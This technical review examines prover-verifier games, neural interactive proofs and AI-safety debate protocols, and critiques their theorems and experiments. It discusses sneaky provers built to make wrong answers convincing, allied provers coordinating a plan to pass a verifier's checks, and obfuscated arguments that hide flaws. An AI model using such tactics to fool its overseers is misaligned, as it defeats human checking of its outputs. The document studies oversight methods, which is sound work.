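A solver first learns to get right answers, and its weights then stay fixed. A translator reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a new solution. The translation is "faithful" if it ends in the solver's answer, whether or not that answer is right. The sneaky translator's solution has to end in a wrong answer, so the translator also receives the right answer to avoid. The verifier reads translations of both kinds and predicts which have correct answers.

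Faithfulness in this sense applies only to the answer. The translator may give a different argument than the solver did, so a reader learns whether the answer is right but not necessarily how the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues accept this as part of what legibility means and treat explaining a model's own reasoning as a separate problem.

Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness. In the 2024 game, the helpful prover had to be correct on every problem. Under their definition, the verifier only has to accept the faithful translation when its answer is correct, so a solver that sometimes fails can still be part of a complete and sound system.

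They prove that when the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound.

If all three conditions hold, no player can gain by changing its strategy. The verifier makes no errors, so it can't improve. If the solver is right, the faithful translation gets full acceptance, the best possible result. If the solver is wrong, the verifier rejects every translation that keeps the solver's answer, by soundness, and changing the answer would lower the translator's reward because it violates the translator's role. The sneaky translator can't gain either, because the verifier rejects every wrong answer, whatever the argument for it.

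At an equilibrium, completeness and soundness follow much as they did in the 2021 game. Here, the sneaky translator would exploit any false solution the verifier credits. The new step is to show faithfulness. An unfaithful translator could earn more by restoring the solver's answer, so it can't be part of an equilibrium.

Like the earlier proofs, this one assumes an error-free verifier, and the theorem does not require the steps of a translation to support the translation's conclusion.

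### Accuracy without a measure of legibility

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, as both the solver and the translator, and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They trained on 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of grade-school problems, and tested on 1,024. They also built their own version of the 2024 game for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy on the test problems |
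|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the 2024 game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so practically no accuracy was lost. This follows almost directly from the design, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A translator that wrote nonsense and then copied the answer would also score about 57%. The legibility tax is a trade-off between accuracy and ease of checking, and Kim and Lee measured only accuracy. They acknowledge that they ran no tests with people, and they provide sample solutions instead of ratings.

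In one discouraging sample, the problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. The two solutions differ mainly in the last number, so a reader has to do the addition to tell which is right. The untrained translator's solution was wordy but included the addition.

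Kim and Lee regard the shorter version as an improvement because it is more direct. It may well be easier to follow for a verifier that can add 42 and 126 by itself. The verifier, Qwen2-1.5B, is smaller than the prover, Llama-2-7b-chat, but it isn't clear that it was weaker at arithmetic. Qwen2-1.5B belongs to a newer model family, and Llama-2-7b-chat could solve only one problem in ten before training. With a verifier a third as large as Qwen2-1.5B, Kim and Lee saw little improvement in legibility.

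The 22.3% is also a poor guide to the 2024 game. OpenAI's helpful prover kept half of the improvement from correctness training. Kim and Lee's kept about a quarter, rising from 9.6% to 22.3% while the solver rose from the same start to 57.0%. Their version used much smaller models, a different loss for the verifier and a different reinforcement-learning method, and it gave the sneaky prover the right answers. They stopped it after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They add that their helpful prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low score. The solver in the decoupled game could reason first.

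A fairer test would let the helpful prover reason privately first, or start it from the trained solver's weights. If its accuracy then came close to 57%, the extra reasoning or training would explain most of the gap, and the separate translator would matter less. The replication does confirm that the older game can reduce accuracy in another family of models, and that the helpful prover's accuracy again begins to fall partway through a round.

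### When the solver is wrong

The trained solver gets 43% of the test problems wrong, and on those problems a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer. In the theorem's game, the translator's reward increases with how convincing it is. Kim and Lee note in their proof that both translators, including the one meant to be deployed, are then trying to trick the verifier.

The training reward is different. As in the 2024 game, it compares each translation's score with the average for its group and penalises those at or below the average, here by 2. A faithful translation above the average earns its relative score if the solver was right and loses that amount if the solver was wrong. For four faithful translations of the same solution, the rewards might be as follows.

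| Score relative to the group | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| +1.4 | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.4 | −2 | −2 |

The change of sign removes the incentive to make a wrong answer as convincing as possible, but it doesn't reward the translator for exposing the error. A translation that makes the solver's mistake easy to see will probably score below the average and lose 2, the same as one that changes the answer. A translation does best when it is slightly more convincing than the other attempts.

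The theorem doesn't cover this reward, since it requires that a more convincing faithful translation always earns more and that an unfaithful translation always earns less than a faithful one. The mismatch may do little harm to soundness, because that part of the proof depends on the sneaky translator, whose reward keeps its sign. The sneaky translator also needed more steps to find convincing falsehoods in the second round than in the first. But the accuracy figures don't measure how often the verifier accepts a faithful translation of a wrong answer. For someone relying on the verifier, that rate matters far more than the 0.1 points of accuracy lost through translation.

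## Neural interactive proofs: dialogue and worst-case loss

In the games described so far, the verifier reads what a prover sends and never asks a question. They therefore don't cover the graph protocol with the hidden coin, in which the verifier speaks first. Hammond and Adam-Day, in a 2024 preprint that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, describe a general game in which the players can exchange many messages. They also change the verifier's objective from minimising its average loss to minimising its errors on the inputs where it does worst.

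### Channels, turns and four conditions

In the general game, players write messages in channels. Each channel's members see everything written in it, and a rule, which can be random, determines who may write in each channel at each turn. All players see the input at the start, and the game ends when the verifier writes "accept" or "reject" in a channel reserved for its decision.

Each of the earlier games is a particular choice of channels and rules. In the single-message game, the prover writes once and the verifier decides. In the Merlin-Arthur game, a random rule picks Merlin or Morgana to write, and Arthur can't tell which because messages don't identify their sender. Separate channels let a verifier question two provers that can't see each other's messages.

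Hammond and Adam-Day propose a basic protocol, called nip, in which one prover and one verifier take turns until the verifier decides. The graph protocol has this form. In the code example, the verifier could ask what a function returns for an empty list and then check the answer against the code.

To count as a prover-verifier game, a game also has to meet four conditions:

1. The deciding verifier's loss is lower exactly when it is more likely to give the right answer.
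2. The verifier can't solve the problem without help. If the provers send random messages, even its best strategy does much worse than the best possible result.
3. Any prover could solve the problem if it made the decision itself.
4. The players' interests don't fully agree. Some change of strategies helps a verifier without helping a prover.

The second and third conditions make the verifier need the prover, and the fourth gives it a reason to distrust the prover. The definition doesn't specify the losses, and the choice of losses determines whether an equilibrium is a valid proof system.

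### Why an average loss fails

Anil and colleagues proved that an average log loss works in the single-message game if the verifier leads and an error-free checker is available. Without such a checker, the wrong verifier can have the lower loss.

Suppose the only claims are a true one with probability 0.3, a common false one with probability 0.6, and a rare false one with probability 0.1. The prover's messages carry no information, so the verifier can only choose how to mix four rules: reject only the common false claim, reject only the rare false claim, reject everything, or accept everything.

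An even mix of the first two rules always accepts the true claim and accepts each false claim half the time. Its completeness error is 0 and its soundness error is 0.5, so it is valid. But a different mix has a much lower average loss.

| | Even mix | Mix with the lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the true claim | 1 | 0.75 |
| Accepts the common false claim | 0.5 | 0 |
| Accepts the rare false claim | 0.5 | 0.75 |
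| Average log loss | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Completeness error plus soundness error | 0.5 | 1 |

The second mix puts a weight of 0.75 on "reject only the common false claim" and 0.25 on "reject everything". These weights minimize the average loss. If r is the weight on "reject everything" and the rest is on "reject only the common false claim", the average loss is −0.3 ln(1 − r) − 0.1 ln r, which is lowest at r = 0.25. Moving a little weight to "reject only the rare false claim" would add 0.6 to the loss per unit of weight and subtract only 0.4. Moving weight to "accept everything" would also increase the loss.

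This verifier accepts the true claim and the rare false claim equally often, so even repeating the procedure can't tell them apart. Repetition does help with the even mix. Accepting a claim only if all ten of ten runs accept it would mean always accepting the true claim and accepting a given false one with probability 1 in 1,024.

The prover can't affect the outcome here, so the verifier-leading equilibria are the verifier's lowest-loss mix paired with any prover. That mix is not valid. The even mix is valid, but its loss is higher, so it is not an equilibrium. Replacing the log loss with a plain error rate would not help, because the verifier would then put all its weight on "reject only the common false claim". It would be wrong 10% of the time, but it would accept the rare false claim every time.

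### The published counterexample

Hammond and Adam-Day make the same point in Proposition 7. Once the verifier can err, being an equilibrium of the single-message game is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. Their proof, only half of which works, uses the inputs 0 to 3, where the odd inputs are true claims, and a prover that sends a number from 0 to 3.

For that half, the verifier accepts only messages 1 and 2 with probability 5/8 and only messages 0 and 1 with probability 3/8. Message 1 is therefore always accepted, message 2 is accepted 5/8 of the time and message 0 is accepted 3/8 of the time. One of the prover's three strategies sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones. Paired with this verifier, it forms a valid proof system, because no available strategy gets a false claim accepted more than 5/8 of the time. But the prover can do better by sending 2 for input 2, so the pair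 is not an equilibrium. The failure is mild because the verifier doesn't change and the new pair is also valid.

The other half claims that an invalid pair is the game's only equilibrium. In that pair, the prover sends 3 for input 3, and the verifier accepts 3 only some of the time. But the prover has another strategy that sends 1 for input 3 and the same messages for the other inputs. The verifier always accepts 1, so the prover would switch, and this pair is not an equilibrium. If the strategies follow the proof's formulas, the verifier's best choice is an even mix of its first two rules, with errors of 0 and 0.5, and the resulting equilibrium is valid. The version published at ICLR has the same flaw. The proposition is still true, because the example with three claims proves both halves.

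### Losses made from the two errors

The nip losses avoid averaging. For a given verifier and prover, let c be the verifier's highest probability of error on any true claim, and s its highest probability of error on any false claim. The losses are

- verifier: c + s
- prover: c − s

Both players' objectives favour accepting true claims, but they conflict on false ones. Unlike the average loss, the worst-case loss doesn't depend on how often an input comes up. In the example with three claims, the verifier's worst-case loss is 0.5 for the even mix and 1 for the mix that the average loss favoured, so minimising it now selects the even mix, which is the valid one.

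In Hammond and Adam-Day's code example, minimising the average loss gives a verifier that is probably right about a new program, though a prover may still be able to fool it with some incorrect code. Minimising the worst-case loss aims for a verifier that is unlikely to be fooled by any code.

Strictly speaking, nip doesn't satisfy the first of the four conditions, which ties the verifier's loss to its overall chance of being right. The even mix is right 65% of the time and the other mix 85% of the time, but the even mix has the lower loss under nip. The condition works for games where the loss measures average accuracy, but it needs rewording for games like nip, where the loss measures the worst case.

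### What Theorem 8 establishes

Theorem 8 states that when a problem has a valid proof system, a prover and verifier form such a system if and only if they are an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium of nip.

The idea behind it is sound, and is easiest to see when the prover replies optimally. If the prover can choose its messages separately for each input, it can minimize c and maximize s at the same time for a given verifier. The s in the verifier's loss is then its true soundness error, the highest that any prover could achieve. A verifier that leads therefore chooses the strategy with the lowest true c + s. If any valid system exists, that minimum is below 1, so the equilibrium is valid.

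The converse holds only for approximate equilibria. A verifier with errors adding up to 0.9 is valid, but it isn't at an exact equilibrium if another verifier could reach 0.5. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore give each player a tolerance, the amount by which its loss may exceed the best it could achieve. They set the verifier's tolerance at 1 minus the lowest loss it can secure. If that loss is 0.5, the tolerance is also 0.5, and every verifier with a loss below 1 is within it.

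But a valid system is already defined as one with a loss below 1. Calculating the tolerance also requires knowing the lowest achievable loss, which means having more or less solved the problem. The theorem therefore restates the search for a proof system as a search for an equilibrium, without making it easier. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that finding the equilibrium is "far from straightforward". The theorem is useful because it shows that c + s is the right quantity to minimise, rather than the average log loss.

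The tolerance also allows verifiers that are barely useful. If c and s are both 0.49, the verifier accepts true claims 51% of the time and false ones 49% of the time. Reducing both errors to 1% by majority vote would take about 13,500 independent runs.

### A gap in the proof

The printed proof that a valid system is an equilibrium relies on the claim that no other prover can have a higher soundness error than the system's own prover. This claim doesn't follow from validity, as stated in the proof, because validity limits the soundness error any prover can achieve but doesn't imply that the system's own prover reaches that limit.

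One round of the graph protocol is a counterexample. Suppose the prover answers correctly when the graphs differ and stays silent when they are the same. The verifier makes no mistakes with this prover, so the measured c and s are both 0. If the prover instead guesses when the graphs are the same, the verifier accepts the false claim half the time, which raises s to 0.5.

The prover's tolerance has a related problem. The proof sets it at 1 minus the lowest verifier loss in any valid system, measured with that system's own prover. In the graph protocol, the silent prover brings the loss down to 0, so the tolerance is 1. The best possible prover, which always answers correctly for true claims and guesses for false ones, has a loss of −0.5. Any prover with a loss below 0.5 therefore counts as replying well enough.

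That includes a prover that guesses on false claims and deliberately gives the wrong answer to 90% of the verifier's questions about true ones. This prover's loss is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the verifier's loss is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Under the cautious definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier has to plan for the most harmful reply within the tolerance. It would do better to accept everything, which gives it a loss of 1 whatever the prover does. The graph protocol is valid, but it fails the verifier's side of the test, which this direction of the proof does not cover.

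The result holds if the prover's reply must be exactly optimal. The verifier's loss against that reply is its true c + s, which is below 1 exactly when the verifier can be part of a valid system. This corrected result covers only systems in which the prover also lies as well as it can, so the silent prover's system would be valid but not an equilibrium. This seems a minor limitation, since soundness is a property of the verifier.

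A prover network of limited size may not be able to adjust its reply to each input separately. Improving its arguments for false claims might weaken its proofs of true ones, so its best strategy could leave c above the minimum or s below the maximum. The verifier's measured loss would then differ from its true c + s.

### From a sample of inputs to the worst one

A verifier in training sees only a finite set of labelled inputs, and the worst input may not be among them. The simplest approach is to minimise the average error on the sample and hope that the worst case also improves. Hammond and Adam-Day give two conditions under which this works, in Proposition 9:

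- **The sample represents the worst case.** For every strategy, the highest error on a large enough sample is close to the highest error on any input.
- **A good average implies a good worst case within the sample.** The strategy with the lowest average error on the sample has a highest error there that exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most an allowance ρ.

If both hold, then with high probability the trained system's worst error exceeds the best possible by at most slightly more than ρ. A worst error below one half would be enough for validity with respect to the prover it trained with, because c and s would then sum to less than 1.

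The conditions are demanding. To show that they can hold, Hammond and Adam-Day consider a regression problem in which the loss changes with the input at a rate of at most L, a constant. They cover the input space with small balls and draw enough samples for each ball to contain at least one. The worst input is then close to a sampled input, so the two have almost the same loss.

The number of balls grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose each input consists of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the sampled worst case must be within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. If the distance between two inputs is the largest difference between their corresponding numbers, the formula requires 51 samples for inputs of one number and about 260 billion for inputs of ten.

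Yes-or-no problems fit the smoothness condition poorly. A verifier that accepts everything has a loss of 0 on true claims and 1 on false ones, so its loss jumps wherever a true claim and a false one are close together. In the code dataset that Hammond and Adam-Day built, the median edit distance between a buggy program and the correct one is seven characters, so L has to be at least 1/7 per character. For an accuracy of 0.1, every program would then need a sampled neighbour less than one character away, which means the sample would have to contain every program.

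The allowance ρ is small only if serious failures are common. It equals the gap between the verifier's worst loss and the lowest average loss that the condition permits. If the worst loss is 0.9 and at least half the inputs have that loss, the average is at least 0.45 and the allowance is at most 0.45. If only one input in a hundred has that loss and the rest have none, the allowance is 0.89 and the guarantee is very weak. Rare failures are the main reason to use a worst-case loss, but the condition excludes them. Hammond and Adam-Day say that they meant the proposition only to "gesture at" the kind of problem where average training suffices, and that optimising the worst case is intractable for very complex real-world tasks.

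### An adversary that chooses the inputs

The alternative is to search for bad inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day add a third player, an adversary, which picks one true claim and one false claim and tries to maximise the verifier's loss, which is the sum of its errors on the two. The prover's loss is the verifier's error on the true claim minus its error on the false one. The verifier commits first, then the prover, then the adversary.

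If the adversary always finds the worst pair, these losses are the same as c + s and c − s. This is essentially the whole proof of Proposition 10, which states that the equilibria of the two games match. In the example with three claims, the adversary would pick the true claim and the rare false one against the verifier that the average loss favoured, for a total error of 1. The verifier's best strategy is again the even mix, which limits the total error to 0.5.

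This approach replaces a very large sample with an adversary that can produce any input with its correct label. For code, the adversary can produce a false claim fairly easily by inserting a bug and finding a test that the program fails. Producing a true claim is harder because passing a set of tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. A mislabelled program would train the verifier to make a mistake.

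A trained adversary may also miss the worst input, and then the verifier's loss covers only the failures the adversary found. Training may cycle as well. If the verifier learns to reject only the common false claim, the adversary switches to the rare one, and if the verifier then shifts all its weight to rejecting that one, the adversary switches back. To reach the even mix, the verifier must anticipate how the adversary will respond, just as it must with the prover.

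### Making the verifier lead

Ordinary gradient descent updates each player as if the other will not change. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) gives an update rule for the leader that accounts for the follower's response. Hammond and Adam-Day propose using this rule with the verifier as leader.

An artificial example with one number per player shows how the rule works. Suppose the verifier gives a weight v to a superficial cue, such as confident wording, and the prover puts an effort p into faking it. Their losses are

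- verifier: ½(v − 1)² + ½p²
- prover: ½(p − 2v)²

The cue helps the verifier when nobody fakes it, so with p fixed, the verifier would choose v = 1. But the prover's best reply is p = 2v, and faking hurts the verifier.

The ordinary slope of the verifier's loss is v − 1. The corrected slope adds the effect of the prover's response, which is the product of two quantities:

- **How much the prover's choice affects the verifier's loss.** Here, this slope is p.
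- **How far the prover's best choice moves when v changes.** This is minus the mixed second derivative of the prover's loss, divided by its second derivative in p. Here it is −(−2)/1 = 2.

The corrected slope is therefore v − 1 + 2p. The table shows where training settles under this rule, under ordinary gradient descent, and under an approximation, discussed below, that needs less computation.

| What the verifier anticipates | v | p | Verifier's loss |
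|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| One prover step, of size 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| The prover's full response | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For networks, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the prover's loss. A prover with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10<sup>18</sup> entries, and Hammond and Adam-Day call the calculation intractable for large provers. Their printed update is missing a pair of brackets, so the correction has the wrong sign and no step size.

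The rule assumes that the prover stays close to its best reply, so the prover has to learn much faster than the verifier. In the proof by Fiez and colleagues, the ratio of the leader's learning rate to the follower's shrinks towards zero. The verifier also needs the rule's correction. In the example, a verifier that follows its ordinary slope ends up at v = 1 even when a very fast prover keeps p at 2v. The earlier result of Fiez and Ratliff, in which the slower player leads without any correction, applies to zero-sum games. It doesn't cover nip, where both players want true claims accepted.

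### What local convergence leaves out

For games that aren't zero-sum, Fiez and colleagues prove convergence only from a starting point near a stable equilibrium, and that equilibrium is only local. The prover can't improve its reply by changing its weights slightly, but a very different prover might still fool the verifier. Soundness has to hold against that prover too, so a local equilibrium doesn't guarantee it. Anil and colleagues' convergence result for verifier-led games is also only local, even on their single-bit task.

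The correction also does not help with the deadlock in which the prover sends filler and the verifier ignores it. If the messages do not affect the verdict, changing the prover does not change either player's loss. The slope that the correction depends on and the Hessian are then both zero, so the Hessian cannot be inverted. Training has to avoid the deadlock in some other way, such as by pretraining the prover.

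The Hessian may also not be invertible in ordinary play. If a prover has two equally convincing ways to phrase a proof, moving between them may leave its loss unchanged, and the formula then doesn't determine a single best response.

### Anticipating one step

The middle row of the table uses the approximation that takes less computation. The verifier predicts the prover's next gradient step instead of its full response, so the prover's step size replaces the inverse Hessian. This is the rule in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), known as LOLA. A LOLA learner evaluates its own payoff after the opponent's predicted step and adjusts its strategy to steer that step in its favour. In the example, looking ahead one step of size 0.1 removes a little over half of the avoidable loss.

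LOLA became known for learning tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. But *COLA* (2022) explains that LOLA can also push players away from a stable resting point, because the steering term may not be zero there. If both players use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is a simple gradient learner that it can steer.

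*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) deals with this by blending LOLA with LookAhead, an older rule in which a player predicts the opponent's next step without trying to influence it. Hammond and Adam-Day cite this method because it converges locally to stable fixed points when both players use it.

Those fixed points are not necessarily solutions to the verifier-led game, though. They are points where neither player would change by following its ordinary slope. In the example with the faked cue, the fixed point is v = 1, where the verifier's loss is 2, but the verifier-led solution is v = 0.2, where the loss is 0.4. This mismatch doesn't arise in the single-message game when an error-free verifier is available, because every verifier-leading equilibrium is then also a Nash equilibrium. It can arise when the verifier has to tolerate some errors, which is the situation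 nip was meant to handle.

### Which player should learn faster

In theory, verifier-led games need a fast prover, but Anil and colleagues used a fast verifier in the erasure task. In FindThePlus, they favoured the prover only once the verifier was doing well.

Early in training, a fast prover would only learn to exploit the verifier's initial mistakes. Once the verifier has a workable rule, a faster prover exposes that rule's weaknesses. No theorem covers changing speeds partway through training.

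Hammond and Adam-Day did not close this gap in their experiments. When they trained networks to settle whether two graphs are isomorphic, they used independent reinforcement learning, in which neither player anticipates the other's updates. They list as a limitation that they did not use the more advanced methods for worst-case loss and Stackelberg equilibria.

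## Several provers, and proofs that reveal only the answer

In nip, the verifier questions a single prover. A second prover can be an opponent that attacks the first one's claims, or an ally whose answers the verifier checks against the first one's. Each arrangement lets the verifier check things it couldn't check by questioning one prover.

### Opponents before a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two models argue for different answers while a weaker judge picks the winner. Hammond and Adam-Day treat this as a prover-verifier game. Each prover declares an answer and is rewarded if the verifier chooses it, while the verifier is rewarded for choosing the right one. Because the provers' rewards are directly opposed, each has an incentive to expose the other's false claims.

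Suppose prover A claims that a program outputs 1 after 1,048,576 steps. A writes down what the program's memory contains at the halfway point, and prover B picks the half that it disputes. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left for the verifier to check. If A's claim is false, at least one of the halves is false in every round, so B can always pick a false half and leave the verifier with a false step. If A's claim is true and A is honest, every half is true, so the last step is correct whichever halves B picks.

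The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a short debate can settle an exponentially long computation. Irving and colleagues prove that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE if both sides play optimally. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. For any problem debate can decide, the number of positions the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

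One prover is also enough for PSPACE, but an opponent helps when the answer depends on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the single-prover result requires an exact mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgement. Debate can treat the human as a black box because it needs a judgement only on the final disputed step. For example, if one bad clause out of 1,000 makes a contract unacceptable, a verifier facing a single prover may have to show a human every clause, whereas in a debate the opponent can point to the bad one.

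### Allies questioned separately

Hammond and Adam-Day's mnip game has two allied provers, each with the same loss as the prover in nip. The verifier questions them in separate channels, so neither sees the other's conversation.

Suppose two provers falsely claim that they can colour the corners of a triangle red or blue so that no two corners share a colour. The verifier independently picks a random corner for each prover and asks for that corner's colour. If both provers get the same corner, their answers must agree; otherwise, they must differ.

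The provers' best strategy is to agree beforehand on a colouring such as red, red, blue. They then fail only if the verifier asks one about the first corner and the other about the second, which is 2 of the 9 pairs of questions. The soundness error is therefore 7/9, and repetition can reduce it. But if the second prover can overhear the first one's question, the first can always answer red, and the second can answer red for the same corner and blue for any other. They then pass every time, as would a single prover that heard both questions.

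| Arrangement | What the provers want | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| One prover in a dialogue (nip) | Acceptance | PSPACE |
| Two opponents (debate) | To beat each other | PSPACE |
| Two allies questioned separately (mnip) | Acceptance | NEXP |
| Debate with separately questioned copies of each side | To beat each other | NEXP |

### A plan agreed in advance

Theorem 11 extends Theorem 8, the equilibrium result for nip, to two provers. When a problem has a valid proof system, a verifier and two provers form such a system if and only if they are an approximate verifier-leading correlated Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof follows that of Theorem 8 and has the same gap.

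In a correlated equilibrium, players can base their choices on a shared random signal, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they randomise independently. The theorem needs the shared signal because the provers can agree on a plan and a source of randomness before the questioning. In the triangle example, they may want to vary which corner is blue, since a verifier could learn to ask about a fixed weak spot. If a shared signal picks the blue corner, they still pass 7 times in 9. If each prover picks it independently, they often contradict each other and pass only 13 times in 27.

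Soundness must also hold when both provers change their plan together. Suppose a badly trained verifier accepts whenever both provers answer "green" but rejects if only one does. If the provers follow the red, red, blue plan, neither can exploit this flaw by switching alone, but they could pass every time by both switching to "green". Hammond and Adam-Day's definition of a correlated equilibrium requires only that neither prover gain by departing from the plan alone. Their proof treats the two provers as a single player, which gives the stronger condition required for soundness.

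### Two copies of one model

Provers count as separate if they can't communicate during the questioning. They can agree on a plan beforehand, so they can also share weights. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore lets the verifier run several copies of one language model, or query the same model again with the earlier messages removed from its context.

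The separation fails if the copies share memory or a file they can both write to, or if the verifier quotes one copy's answer in its question to the other. It also fails if a prover can work out the other's question from its own. For example, if the verifier always asked the second prover about the next corner of the triangle, the provers could pass if the first always answered red and the second always answered blue.

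Using copies also limits which questions are useful, because two identical copies tend to give the same answer to the same question, right or wrong. In the triangle, asking about the same corner forces the provers to use the same colouring, but only questions about different corners expose the flaw. Similarly, asking two copies what a function returns for an empty list may catch an improvised answer but not a mistake that both make. A better test would ask one copy about the function and the other about code that depends on its result.

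Hammond and Adam-Day used GPT-4o for both provers when they tried mnip on the problem of deciding whether a program does what a written request asks. In the two mnip conversations they print, the verifier never sends both provers the same question, so it makes little use of the provers' separation.

### When the honest side cannot find the flaw

The debate about the program relies on B being able to tell which half is false. Working this out might take B exponentially long, even if A's lie took no effort.

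*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the obfuscated arguments problem with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and A claims that x is prime. A divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both provers know from a fast test that x is not prime, so they know that one of the ten claims is false. But finding out which one would help B to factor x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If B guesses a range each time and A divides it into ten again, the chance that B's range still contains the factor after six rounds is one in a million. The problem also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

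Doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2023 paper, requires that the honest prover be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. In the simplest version, one prover, A, writes out the whole argument, the other, B, names one faulty step, and the verifier checks only that step. B can find the fault by working through the steps, so A can't make it computationally hard to find. In an example about drafting a legal contract, the number of sentences a human has to read doesn't grow with the contract's length.

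The protocol depends on three assumptions:

- **A complete argument exists.** It must be short enough for A to write out, and people must be able to check every step if they had the time.
- **The provers can predict human judgement.** They have to know how a person would judge each step without asking.
- **The conclusion isn't too sensitive.** If people's judgements vary, shifting the probability of each judgement by at most δ must change the probability of the conclusion by less than Kδ, for some modest K.

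The number of human judgements then grows as K² but not with the length of the argument. It can still be enormous, since the printed protocol samples the disputed step 192d² ln 100 times, where d is 150K, or about 20 million times when K is 1. These constants were chosen for the proof and are a poor guide to what a practical version would need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, with different constants.

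### Estimating where the flaw might be

Writing out every step sacrifices the main advantage of the original debate, which examines only a small part of the argument. Prover-estimator debate tries to keep that advantage. B no longer has to find the flaw and only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. One round goes like this:

1. The prover splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
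2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and predicts whether its estimated probability is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the claim for the next round.

If the prover correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, it gains the size of that error, and otherwise it loses the same amount. Human judgement determines the error in the last round. In earlier rounds, the old estimate is checked against the estimator's new probabilities for the smaller subclaims.

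In the example with x, the estimator can assume that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and assign each range an equal probability. Each of the prover's ten claims is then 90% likely to be true. If the prover can't locate the factor either, it might pick a range at random and challenge the 90% as too low. It would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 once in ten, averaging zero. The estimator has to consider the claims together. Ten independent claims with a probability of 90% would all be true 35% of the time, but these ten can't all be true because x isn't prime.

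Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover from gaining by lying, on average over the inputs, and needs only moderately more computation than the prover. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims per round. Going from two subclaims to ten multiplies this factor by about 17 million, so q has to stay small. The proof builds the estimator using the true answers to the subclaims, which nobody can compute efficiently, so it doesn't show that training will find such an estimator.

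An honest prover wins only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find it works has a ρ of 4. If an argument fails whenever any of its q subclaims fails, ρ is q.

The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is 32 for a ρ of 2 and 100,000 for a ρ of 10. The protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence than to long mathematical proofs. An unstable argument may lose even if it is correct, but instability doesn't help a dishonest prover. In the original paper, the definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which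 the July 2026 version corrects.

In this game the prover commits first, unlike in nip. The judge's rules are fixed, so there is no verifier to train. The proof constructs the estimator in response to a particular prover.

### Doing without the opponent

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable models, at least one of which is truthful. They return to a single prover and ask when it can prove claims that depend on human judgement. An earlier result they cite shows that it can't do so in general, because the conclusion may depend on every judgement being right, as in the example of the contract that a single clause can ruin.

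Spot checks are enough if a small share of wrong judgements wouldn't change the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion changes only if more than 5% of the judgements are wrong. A prover with a false conclusion must then have misreported more than 5% of them, and 60 random checks would miss every misreported judgement less than 5% of the time. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover could adjust its answers to fit the checks, so Chen and colleagues have it commit to them beforehand by sending checksums, short codes calculated from the answers.

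They argue that this assumption is natural, because a conclusion that a few human errors could overturn means little. Asking several people and taking the majority answer can make some tasks robust to a few errors, but it won't help with mistakes that most people make.

### Conversations that a simulator could fake

A proof can reveal more than whether a claim is true. For example, a renumbering that proves two graphs isomorphic also shows how to match their vertices. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

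The formal definition uses a simulator, which is a program that has no access to the prover and is no more powerful than the verifier. For every possible verifier, there must be a simulator that produces nearly the same conversations as the verifier and prover would have on true claims. The verifier could then run the simulator to learn anything it could learn from talking to the prover.

In the graph protocol with the hidden coin, a simulator can easily reproduce the honest verifier's conversation. It tosses the coin, shuffles the chosen graph and writes down the coin's result as the prover's reply. But a dishonest verifier could send a graph it found elsewhere, and the prover's reply would reveal which of the two graphs it matches. The definition therefore covers every verifier, including dishonest ones.

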